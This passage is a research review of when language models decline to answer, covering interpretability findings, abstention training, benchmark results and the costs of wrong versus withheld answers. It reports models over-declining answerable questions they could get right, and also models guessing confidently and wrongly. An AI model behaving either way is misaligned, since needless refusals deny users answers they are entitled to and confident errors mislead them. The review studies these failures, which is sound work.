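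The model doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin. The question still activates features that favour naming a sport, but nothing suppresses the "can't answer" group, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. The model therefore apologises and says it can't find a record of him. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, it named a sport apparently at random, such as chess. This crude forced-answer test suggests that the model declined a question it didn't know the answer to.

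When the model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and helped to suppress the "can't answer" group. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, the model declined. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, until they turned the known-answer features up, and then it invented a reply.

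Anthropic's researchers think the model learned to decline during post-training. When they gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". Fine-tuning teaches the model not to guess when acting as the assistant, which would explain why the chat format itself activates the "can't answer" features. But they examined only the finished model, so they did not see this connection form.

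The account is also incomplete. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

### Signals that exist before post-training

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar signals in pretrained models in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

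To find the signals they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activity x at one point as a sum of a few directions:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of a direction on the current input, and b is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero. For each direction, the researchers compared how often known and unknown names activated it. The directions that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers and separated them for all four kinds of name. One direction in the smaller Gemma model responds to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

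The researchers then added the unknown-name direction to the activity of the chat version of this model. The model went from declining some of 100 questions about unknown names to declining nearly all of them. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Adding the known-name direction made it decline only slightly less often, but led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. These effects were weaker in the two larger models, and in Llama the known-name direction did not reduce declining.

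The model's answer depends on the strength of the intervention. Asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unaltered chat model answered Berlin, although he was one of the names it knew nothing about. With a small amount of the unknown-name direction added, it answered only "Germany". With twice that amount, it said it had no access to such information.

Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the pretrained model, and the same directions also changed how often the chat model declined. They conclude that post-training reused an existing signal. Gemma's developers included examples of declining in its fine-tuning data, which may have taught the model to decline when a name is unfamiliar, rather than how to recognise an unfamiliar name.

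The unknown-name direction also interferes with recall. Some of a model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words, fetch facts about a name. In the smaller Gemma model and in Llama, adding the direction made later heads attend less to the name. If this also happens without intervention, a model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar may recall less about it as well as being more likely to decline. A forced-answer test would then miss some of what the model has stored.

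### The parts that push towards answering or declining

A model may register that a question has no answer and still answer it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters for the parts responsible. They used three sets of questions, each half answerable and half not. The unanswerable questions had no definite answer, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or needed several documents, one of which was missing.

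Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible opening a score. The researchers listed 17 openings that usually begin a declining reply, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and counted all others as the start of an answer. They then calculated a margin:

Δ = highest score for an answering opening − highest score for a declining opening.

A margin below zero means the model leans towards declining. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

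The models leaned towards declining many answerable questions, although the paper presents its findings as an explanation of hallucination. On questions that needed several documents, the models on average leaned towards declining 42% of the answerable ones and towards answering only 10% of the unanswerable ones. Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards declining 74% of the answerable ones. The researchers did not force the models to answer, so nobody knows how many of these answerable questions they would have got right.

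To find the parts that matter, they attached an adjustable gate to the output of individual attention heads and MLPs, the other main component of each layer. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them. The parts whose gates resisted one of these pressures form what they call the commit-abstain circuit. It contains between 2% and 12% of a model's parts, with a median of 5.2%.

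Nguyen and colleagues use "commitment-promoting" for the parts that resisted closing and "abstention-promoting" for those that resisted opening. The commitment-promoting parts tend to come earlier in the model. In their account, a model builds up a push towards answering, and the later push towards declining is often too weak to reverse it.

The labels "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" can mislead, because they depend on whether a part favours answering more strongly on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not on whether it favours answering or declining. In the paper's worked example, a part that always favours answering is labelled abstention-promoting because it pushes harder when the question has no answer. Removing the commitment-promoting parts changed 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to declining, the opposite of what the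 label suggests.

Amplifying the parts had the effects expected from their labels. The table shows averages over the ten models and three question sets, in percent. The last row gives results for a small classifier that the researchers trained to decide from the separate contribution of each part of the circuit. Its figure for unanswerable questions can be calculated from the other two in that row.

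| Version | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 32.0 | 29.6 | 69.2 |
| Commitment-promoting parts amplified | 21.0 | 41.8 | 68.6 |
| Abstention-promoting parts amplified | 41.5 | 19.7 | 69.4 |
| Separate classifier | 12.7 | 24.5 | 81.4 |

Amplifying either group reduced one kind of error but increased the other by about as much. It moved the threshold for answering without making the models better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The classifier reduced both kinds of error, so the models' parts carry information about whether a question can be answered that is lost when the models add those parts' contributions together. On two question sets it had not trained on, the classifier still made the right decision more often than the models did, by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

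### Familiar subjects and correct answers

A model can be familiar with a subject without knowing a particular fact about it. If declining depends on familiarity, the model may invent facts about well-known people, as Claude did with Karpathy's paper, or decline questions about unknown people when it could work out the answer. For example, a model told that Michael Batkin is twice as old as his 19-year-old sister could work out that he is 38 without knowing who he is, but it would decline to give his age if the trigger for declining responded only to his name.

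There is better evidence for the first kind of failure. Besides the Karpathy case, Ferrando and colleagues tested the directions on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The known-name direction was active for 6% of the titles in the smaller Gemma model, 13% in Llama and 22% in the larger Gemma model. The unknown-name direction was active for only 53% to 76%. Some of the titles may match older songs or phrases, but the directions clearly miss many subjects that a model can know little about.

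Evidence for the second kind of failure comes mostly from interventions. Adding a direction made a model decline a question about a famous player, but no one has traced a natural case in which an unfamiliar name blocked an answer the model could have given. The dataset used by Ferrando and colleagues contains no such cases, because they counted a name as unknown only if the model got every question about it wrong. They discarded names about which a model knew a single fact, and those would be better to study.

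The questions based on several documents in Nguyen and colleagues' study are another possible source. Answering them doesn't require prior knowledge of the subject, because the documents contain the information needed, yet the models leaned towards declining many of these questions. The models may have lacked confidence in an answer they could have worked out, or been unable to combine the documents.

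Familiarity is probably not the only signal. Claude has features for known answers as well as for known names, and they were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues also found a separate direction in the activity of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model that helps to predict errors. Measured just before each answer began, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The model's activity therefore contained some information about whether the answer would be wrong, but either there was too little to reliably prevent errors or the model didn't use it.

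### Moving the threshold with one problem

A very small amount of training can change how often a reasoning model declines to answer. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 models on a single problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The price drops to $0.20 per minute after 16 minutes, but the problem leaves out the price for the first 16 minutes.

The model learns from a frozen copy of itself. The copy has an instruction to answer questions that can be answered from the given information and to abstain from the rest, while the model in training has no such instruction. The model writes its own attempts at the problem, and training makes its predictions more like the copy's at each step of those attempts. If T is the length of an attempt, the quantity to minimise is

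(1/T) × Σ KL(model without the instruction ‖ copy with the instruction).

The sum covers every word piece in the attempt. Nobody tells the model whether the problem has an answer. Li and Gu updated the model ten times, using 32 attempts for each update, and tested it on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions from mathematics, history and science. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, in percent.

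| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.6 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Original model with the instruction | 90.3 | 0.6 | 74.8 |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0 | 0.9 | 76.7 |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1 | 3.2 | 86.1 |

The model trained on the payphone problem declined about 158 more of the unanswerable questions than the original. It also gave 12 fewer right answers and declined 11 answerable questions, so over-declining could account for nearly all of the lost answers. The 8-billion-parameter model changed in much the same way. When Li and Gu trained the 4-billion-parameter model on a version of the problem that included the missing price, it declined no more unanswerable questions than before. Five short, non-mathematical prompts that also left out necessary information raised the decline rate to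 77% on average.

The training seems to have changed how the model responded to missing information far more than its ability to detect it. A simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal activity separated solvable from unsolvable problems with an AUROC of 0.957, and scored 0.955 on the trained model without refitting. In its written reasoning, the original model pointed out the problem in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but it answered 135 of those anyway. After training, it pointed out the problem somewhat more often, in 356 questions, and answered only 16.

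The change was almost unrelated to the one that would strengthen refusals of harmful requests, which fits the earlier evidence that declining and refusing have different directions.

These results suggest that a model has an internal estimate of whether it can answer, and declines when that estimate falls below a threshold. A little training can change the threshold a lot while barely changing the estimate or the knowledge behind it. The models that Che and colleagues trained with a heavy penalty are consistent with this, since they stopped answering easy questions they could still get right.

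The number of right answers lost when the threshold rises depends on how good the estimate is. Suppose the estimates for questions a model should answer and for those it should decline follow two bell curves of equal width. If the estimate has an AUROC of 0.957, a threshold that blocks 80% of the bad answers also blocks about 6% of the good ones. If the AUROC is 0.73, the same threshold blocks about 49% of the good ones. The 0.957 comes from detecting missing information in Qwen3 and the 0.73 from predicting factual errors in a small Gemma model, so the comparison is only a rough guide. But it shows how more caution could lose few right answers on questions with missing information and many on difficult factual ones.

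Li and Gu saw signs of this problem when they trained for longer. The models gradually declined more of the answerable questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their explanation is that a gap in the model's own knowledge resembles missing information in the question. Li and Gu did not force the models to answer the declined questions, so it isn't clear how many more the models would have answered correctly without the extra caution.

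## How declining varies with difficulty in tested models

A model should decline more often as questions get harder for it, rather than guess. It should also get most of the declined questions wrong when made to answer them; otherwise it is over-declining. Most studies of released models test only one of these, and the results depend on the model's age, the prompt's wording and the question format.

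### Models from 2020 to 2023

The broadest study of difficulty, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), tested ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the research collaboration BigScience. Some had only pretraining, and the others also had post-training. Nine pairs differed only in post-training, so the researchers could separate its effect from that of size.

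The models did five tasks: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another city, answering science questions, and editing or reformatting text. The researchers asked every question in 15 wordings, collected about 4.2 million replies, and used a program to sort them.

To measure difficulty, the researchers asked people how likely an average person would be to fail each kind of question. They looked for a simple property that tracked these estimates, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, "ngiotuq" scored 50 and a 16-letter anagram scored 97.

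Each reply was classified as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Post-trained models gave more correct answers than pretrained models, but also more incorrect answers, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none.

Avoidance can fall after post-training even if the model says "I don't know" more often, because the avoidant group also included refusals on ethical grounds and any text that failed to address the question, which pretrained models often produce. Suppose a pretrained model gets 20 of 100 sums right and 30 wrong, and writes something irrelevant for the other 50. After post-training it gets 40 right and 55 wrong, and declines 5. Avoidance has fallen from 50 to 5, although the model now declines more often than before. Zhou and colleagues found that avoidant replies from post-trained models more often admitted a lack of knowledge, though not in every case.

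As questions got harder, the share of right answers fell on nearly every task but avoidance hardly rose, so these models declined too few hard questions. Avoidance increased weakly for the last three GPT models on anagrams, cities and science, and for a few LLaMA models on anagrams and science. In some other cases it rose at first and then levelled off while wrong answers kept increasing.

Human difficulty predicted the models' errors much better here than in the exam questions Li and colleagues studied. One reason may be that Zhou and colleagues averaged results over 30 bands of difficulty, which removes much of the variation between single questions. No LLaMA model got 60% right even at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions.

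In a second human study, participants marked the models' replies as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions that people recognise as difficult. They rarely made this mistake on easy sums and on a wide range of anagrams, where answers are easy to check. Most participants were not experts, and specialists might have caught more of the science errors. But the models guessed most on the questions where ordinary users were least able to spot wrong answers.

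None of these models reasoned at length before answering or used outside tools, so newer models may behave differently.

### The same questions with and without the option to decline

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. The models first had to choose one of the four, then saw the same questions with a fifth option to decline. The second prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, and the phrase "better to be safe than sorry".

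The totals show the minimum number of declined questions that a model had first answered correctly. GPT-4o got 637 questions right when it had to answer, but later answered only 434 and declined 566. Even if its first answers to those 434 were all correct, it declined at least 203 questions it had first answered correctly, or 36% of the 566. A more realistic estimate is 337 questions, or 60%, which assumes that it got the same number of the 434 right both times. The table shows both figures for three models, with all numbers as percentages.

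| Model | Right when forced | Right with the option | Wrong with the option | Declined | Declined questions first answered correctly: minimum | Declined questions first answered correctly: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 30.0 | 13.4 | 56.6 | 36 | 60 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8 | 40.1 | 16.1 | 43.8 | 22 | 59 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7 | 13.8 | 4.2 | 82.0 | 61 | 66 |

By these estimates, the models were not much more accurate on the questions they answered than they would have been on those they declined. GPT-4o was right on 69% of the questions it answered and would have been right on about 60% of those it declined. Declining those questions is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times the reward for a right one.

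Some of the right answers must have been lucky guesses. If GPT-4o either knew an answer or guessed blindly among the four options, a score of 60% means it knew about 46% of the declined questions. But some wrong options were easy to rule out, such as "Golden Gate" in a question about who had won an engineering award. If the model could always narrow the choice to two, it knew only about 19%. Either way, it was over-declining, because it declined many questions it could answer. However, the prompt urged caution and gave the models a false reason for it, and they might have declined far less without such a prompt.

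Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence or difficulty better predicted which questions a model would decline. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen answer in the first round, and corrected this probability using a separate set of 1,000 questions. For difficulty, they asked GPT-4o each question 20 times, shuffled the options each time, and recorded how often it was right.

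GPT-4o's confidence predicted whether it would decline far better than the question's difficulty did. When its confidence rose by 10 percentage points, its chance of declining fell by about 12 points. Difficulty predicted declining only weakly on its own, and added little once the researchers accounted for confidence. GPT-4o therefore declined questions it usually got right almost as often as questions it usually got wrong. Because the difficulty score comes from GPT-4o's repeated answers, this is better evidence of over-declining than a result based on a single forced answer.

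For two other models, the published equations give the size of the effect. DeepSeek's chance of declining was

σ(2.238 − 1.060 × d),

where σ is the logistic function and d is the share of GPT-4o's 20 attempts that were right. DeepSeek would therefore decline 90% of the questions that GPT-4o always missed, and still decline 76% of those that GPT-4o always got right. The corresponding figures for Gemma 3 27B are 44% and 19%. Both models declined more often on harder questions, as they should, but DeepSeek also declined most of the easy ones. These two figures are less direct evidence, since a question that is easy for GPT-4o may be hard for another model.

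In Gemma and DeepSeek, confidence affected declining even after the researchers accounted for difficulty. A model can be unsure of an answer it usually gets right, and it is then more likely to decline. The models also seemed to use a second, less accurate signal. The researchers showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. These estimates were worse than the answer's probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict which questions each of the four models would decline. Relying on this weaker signal may be one reason the models declined so many questions they could have answered correctly.

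In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only above a stated level of confidence, which they varied from 0 to 100%. For GPT-4o, the stated threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should answer under any threshold below 80%, but by this equation it already declined half the time at a threshold of 46%. DeepSeek came much closer to following the instruction, with a figure of 76%. Gemma's was about 54%, and only after the researchers had tried 20 rewordings of the prompt, because it had largely ignored the original one.

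They also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, half with high confidence and half with low, and calculated the average difference in its internal activity between the two groups. Adding this difference while Gemma answered new questions made it decline less, and subtracting it made it decline more. The share of questions it declined ranged from 7% to 66.5%. At the lowest rate, Gemma answered about 60 more questions per 100 than at the highest, and about half of those additional answers were right. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar split when they amplified parts of other models.

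The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the questions, even with the cautious prompt. Models of the same generation can evidently decline at very different rates when given the same instruction.

### Writing an answer instead of choosing one

The results were very different in OpenAI's comparison on the original SimpleQA, where a model has to write the answer itself. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 51 more than o4-mini but gave only 2 fewer right answers, according to Kalai and colleagues. If the two models knew the same facts, gpt-5-thinking-mini could have answered only about 4% of the extra questions it declined.

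The earlier forced-answer test on GPT-5-mini supports a low figure, with extra right answers on about 9% of the questions it had declined. The estimate for GPT-4o in the multiple-choice version was 60%. The models and prompts differ, but the format probably explains much of the gap, because a model that can't recall who won an award may still recognise the winner's name in a list or rule out the other names.

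These results support the view that, when asked obscure factual questions that need a written answer, models mostly decline the ones they would get wrong. But the results come from small models, and when a model declines many questions, the few per cent it could have answered can include facts it knows well.

### Current models on hard factual questions

Because *AA-Omniscience* contains only difficult questions, it shows how much a model declines on hard questions, but not whether it declines fewer easy ones.

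When the benchmark launched in November 2025, most models guessed. Only three of 36 gave more right answers than wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues report that one model attempted 42% of the questions and every other model attempted at least 65%. GPT-5 got 39% right and answered 81% of the rest wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku was much more cautious: it got 16% right and about 22% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the others.

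The best models now do far better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of the company's benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of answers right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it got 22% wrong and declined or partly answered only 10%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, measured over the questions it did not get right. If c is the percentage right, then

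c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54,

which gives a c of about 59. Carbon therefore got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered more than a third. Per 100 questions, it gave about 9 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon's results are better if a wrong answer costs more than about half of what a right one earns, and Fable's are better if it costs less.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is below the top three, so it is at most 46, which means the model got at most about 49% right. Only about 2% of its answers were wrong, so it must have declined or partly answered at least roughly half of the questions. That would have made it one of the most cautious models on the list in November 2025.

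GPT-6 Astra also declines more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Astra's hallucination rate at the highest reasoning effort was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which adds that accuracy did not fall. The company lists net scores on that version of 44 for Astra at a lower effort setting and 43 for Fable 5.1. Astra's net score at the highest effort was at most 43, which implies that it answered at most about 62% of the questions correctly. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its figures aren't directly comparable with these.

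Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon and Astra tied on the company's index of general ability when Argon came out. Their hallucination rates come from different versions of the benchmark, but the gap between 4% and 51% is wide enough to suggest that equally capable models can differ greatly in how readily they decline. Much of the difference probably comes from choices the developers made in training.

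The benchmark doesn't test models with declining ruled out, so Carbon may have got fewer questions right than Fable either because it could answer fewer correctly or because it declined some it could have answered. Astra matched the accuracy of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but if it was able to answer more questions correctly than Sol, it could still have declined some of them.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, compared several of these models in more detail, using 194 Arctic science questions based on research papers. Each question had one right option, three wrong ones and an option to abstain. The researchers then replaced the right option with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct response. The table gives approximate percentages, calculated from the published scores.

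| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Declined with the right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 3 | 63 | 74 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 19 | 36 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 38 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58 | 42 | 0 | 2 |

When the right option was present, more than 90% of Astra's answers were right. At λ = 1 it scores about 31 points per 100 questions, against 26 for Fable and 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra left many questions unanswered. If it could get at least as many right as GPT-5.6 Sol when forced to answer, it withheld about 23 right answers per 100 questions, equivalent to 37% of the questions it declined. Blind guessing would get 25% of the declined questions right. Declining them as a group would be sensible at λ = 1, although the group may include some that Astra could reliably answer correctly.

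Astra's behaviour with the right option removed suggests that some of its knowledge was shaky. It still answered 26% of the questions, necessarily all wrongly, compared with only 3% answered wrongly before. Most of its right answers therefore became wrong ones instead of declines. A model that firmly knew a finding should usually have noticed that it was missing from the options. The questions may also be at fault, because language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

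Together, the current results are good evidence that some leading models guess less on hard questions than models did in 2025. It is still unclear whether Argon and Astra now decline hard questions they could answer.

### Logic, medicine and other kinds of question

Forced-answer tests outside factual recall are scarce. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran one on logic in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite a set of facts and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. They then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every conclusion in the main test was definitely true or false.

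On average, the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the questions, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On FLD, a set of artificial logic problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 53.0%, and it chose "Unknown" for 42.4% of the questions. Per 100 questions, it gave about 25 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones, which lowers its score at λ = 1.

The researchers then removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions for which the models had chosen it. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they couldn't solve a question, they solved about a third of them. The models also chose "Unknown" fairly consistently. When the researchers repeated the test three times, the models chose it every time for two-thirds of the affected questions.

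This is not clear evidence of over-declining, because "Unknown" is also a regular answer in these logic sets. It means that the facts don't settle whether the conclusion is true, and a model that fails to find a proof may choose it after wrongly concluding that none exists. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen "Unknown", the models' explanations cited the question rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. Removing the option also tells the model that the conclusion must be true or false, so the forced answers may overstate what the models could have solved with the option present.

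The models chose the third option almost as often when it was called "Cerulean" or "Triangular" as when it was called "Unknown". In one reply, a model explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The models still chose "Unknown" much more often on problems whose conclusions were undetermined than on the others.

The models chose "Unknown" more often as proofs needed more steps, so they did respond to difficulty. But on FLD they sometimes chose it for more than 20% of the problems that needed only one to three steps. Difficulty also can't explain why the rates varied so much between sets of questions. LogiQA contains four-option reasoning questions from Chinese civil-service exams. With blind guessing accounted for, DeepSeek-V4-Flash could solve about 65% of them, not far from its 57% on FLD. Yet it chose "Unknown" for only 3.6% of the LogiQA questions, compared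 with 42.4% on FLD.

Relabelling the true-or-false options A, B and C made no difference. A more likely reason than the labels is that questions about whether something follows from a set of facts invite the conclusion that it can't be determined, while a multiple-choice exam question implies that one option is right.

The three models almost never declined medical exam questions. They got 83% to 97% right when they had to answer, and chose "Unknown" for only 0.6% to 2.5% when it was an option. That is too few declined questions to reveal much over-declining. The result is also weak evidence about real medical conversations, where a patient may leave out symptoms and nobody lists the possible answers.

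Post-training seems to contribute to the effect in logic. Ling and colleagues compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 in four sizes. In the two smallest models, instruction tuning raised accuracy but also led to more "Unknown" answers on questions with a definite answer. In the two largest, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, accuracy still improved, and most of the increase in "Unknown" answers disappeared. Ling and colleagues attribute the increase to training examples that give the same reply to questions that can't be answered and questions that are merely hard. Larger models may be better at telling the two apart.

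There seem to be no comparable tests for hard-to-read images or rarely used languages. A useful test for images would have a model read the same text from increasingly blurred photographs, first with and then without the option to decline. For a rarely used language, asking the same questions in English would show whether the model lacked the fact or only had trouble understanding the question.

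## What wrong answers and withheld answers cost the people who ask

The scoring rules used so far give declining 0 points, whoever asks the question. But a person who gets no answer then does something else, such as phoning a pharmacist, searching the web or giving up. Let V be the value of a right answer, H the harm of a wrong one, and D the value of whatever the person ends up with if the model declines. Answering is better when the chance of being right, p, satisfies

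p > (H + D)/(V + H).

The table applies this to five cases, using invented figures and setting V at 1.

| Request | H | D | Answer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medicine dose, with a pharmacist on the phone | 20 | 0.9 | 99.5% |
| The same dose, with nobody to ask and harm from going untreated | 20 | −5 | 71% |
| A legal citation that goes into a court filing unchecked | 50 | 0 | 98% |
| The same citation, looked up in a case database first | 0.1 | 0 | 9% |
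| The title of a half-remembered book | 0.05 | 0 | 5% |

No single threshold suits all of these cases. If a developer chose 75%, the model would give the dose at 80% confidence, which is worth −3.2 points on average, while asking the pharmacist is worth 0.9. It would also withhold the book title at 60% confidence and lose 0.58 points. Raising the threshold would prevent the first mistake but cause more of the second. First drafts are like the book title, since the writer can delete a bad sentence.

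The request often doesn't show which case applies, because a law student and a lawyer about to file a brief may type the same words. The harm can also be hard to foresee. The British consumer organisation Which? found that Copilot gave people false information that they were always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. A traveller who believed it might give up a seat on a later flight and then get no money back. The Open Data Institute, which tests models on questions about British public services, warns that the effects of wrong answers there could be severe and are likely to be invisible. Someone may never apply for a benefit because they got a wrong answer that they don't qualify, or because they got no answer and gave up.

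A withheld answer does less harm if the person has another good source. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people randomly assigned to research political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those assigned a search engine, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. If the chatbots had declined, those people would mainly have lost time. But other sources can be worse than the chatbot. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots were better than search engines, and than the AI summaries shown above search results, at not uncritically spreading falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia. A chatbot that declined these questions might send people to less reliable sources.

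### Replies between an answer and "I don't know"

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models' behaviour, gives the example of a user who sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI counts both "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill is ibuprofen as violations. The model should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine.

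A clarifying question like this helps when the user has the missing information, such as the dog's weight in the *AbstentionBench* dosing question. It does not help when the model lacks the fact, and it takes up the user's time. OpenAI wants a model to ask which Giants team a user means if nothing in the conversation suggests one. But if the user asks about colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to assume Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption, which the user can easily correct.

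A model can search when its own knowledge is missing or out of date. Under OpenAI's rules, a model asked for the population of Paraguay should search, and reciting an old census figure is a violation. But searching does not guarantee a correct answer. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a test of chatbots on news questions in which Claude had the best average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim.

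A partial answer leaves out uncertain details. OpenAI tells its models to do this when the details aren't essential, and to say that "100-150" species of large animals died out in the last ice age instead of inventing an exact figure like 127. But users need to know if something important is missing. Shorter answers also aren't always more accurate, as the Open Data Institute found when models given example answers to follow wrote less and became less accurate.

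A best guess is useful if it has a fair chance of being right and is much easier to check than to find. A guessed book title that is right three times in ten is useful because a search can check it in seconds. A guessed MD5 hash, a 32-character code computed from a piece of text, isn't useful, because a model that hasn't memorised the hash of "gremlin" has practically no chance of guessing it. OpenAI therefore wants the model to name a program that computes the hash, and counts a wrong hash as a violation even if it follows "I believe".

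A hedged answer lets the person asking decide how sure they need to be before acting on it. If they are told an answer is about 60% likely to be right, they can use it to search for a book but phone a pharmacist before relying on it for a drug dose. This works only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate and the person interprets the hedge correctly.

### How people respond to hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without replies from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When replies included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted the system less and agreed with it less often, but got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they followed fewer, though still some, of the wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker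 effects, which could have been due to chance.

The exact words matter a great deal. Zhou and colleagues measured how often people would rely on an answer depending on how it began.

| Opening words | People who would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All their figures are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 ratings per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the range is far wider than the gap in accuracy between hedged and confident answers in their exam test, described earlier. If people reacted to those answers in the same way, they would accept nearly all the confident ones, almost half of which were wrong, and ignore nearly all the hedged ones, a third of which were right. Ignoring a hedged answer does little harm if they then look up the correct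 one, but for someone with nowhere else to look, such a strong hedge is almost the same as declining. "I'm not sure" was also the most common hedge from the chat models.

A hedge is only one influence on how much people rely on a model's answer. *Rel-A.I* (2024) found that they also relied more on models that seemed competent and on answers to questions involving calculations. A percentage would be less ambiguous than "pretty sure", and Microsoft includes "I am 60% confident that..." among its examples for designers. But OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. Microsoft also warns that measures to reduce overreliance on AI can backfire, and advises designers to test them with real users.

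A hedge gives no information if the model attaches it to every answer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and adds "I might be wrong" to all of them. The reader still knows only that each answer has an 80% chance of being right. If the model instead hedges 25 answers, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones, then 93% of the unhedged answers are right and 40% of the hedged ones are, so the reader knows which answers to check.

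Wagner's test of false premises, described earlier, shows how close a model can come to blanket caution. If a third of all questions had a false premise and Llama 3.1 8B were told to look for one in every question, an objection from the model would raise the chance of a false premise from 33% to only 39%. If the model were told to check only doubtful questions, an objection would raise the chance to 60%.

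*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) compares how decisively models word their answers with how confident they are in them. It penalises both needless and missing hedges, and the models did poorly. Developers therefore have to train models to hedge the answers they are unsure of, rather than simply to hedge more.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

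OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

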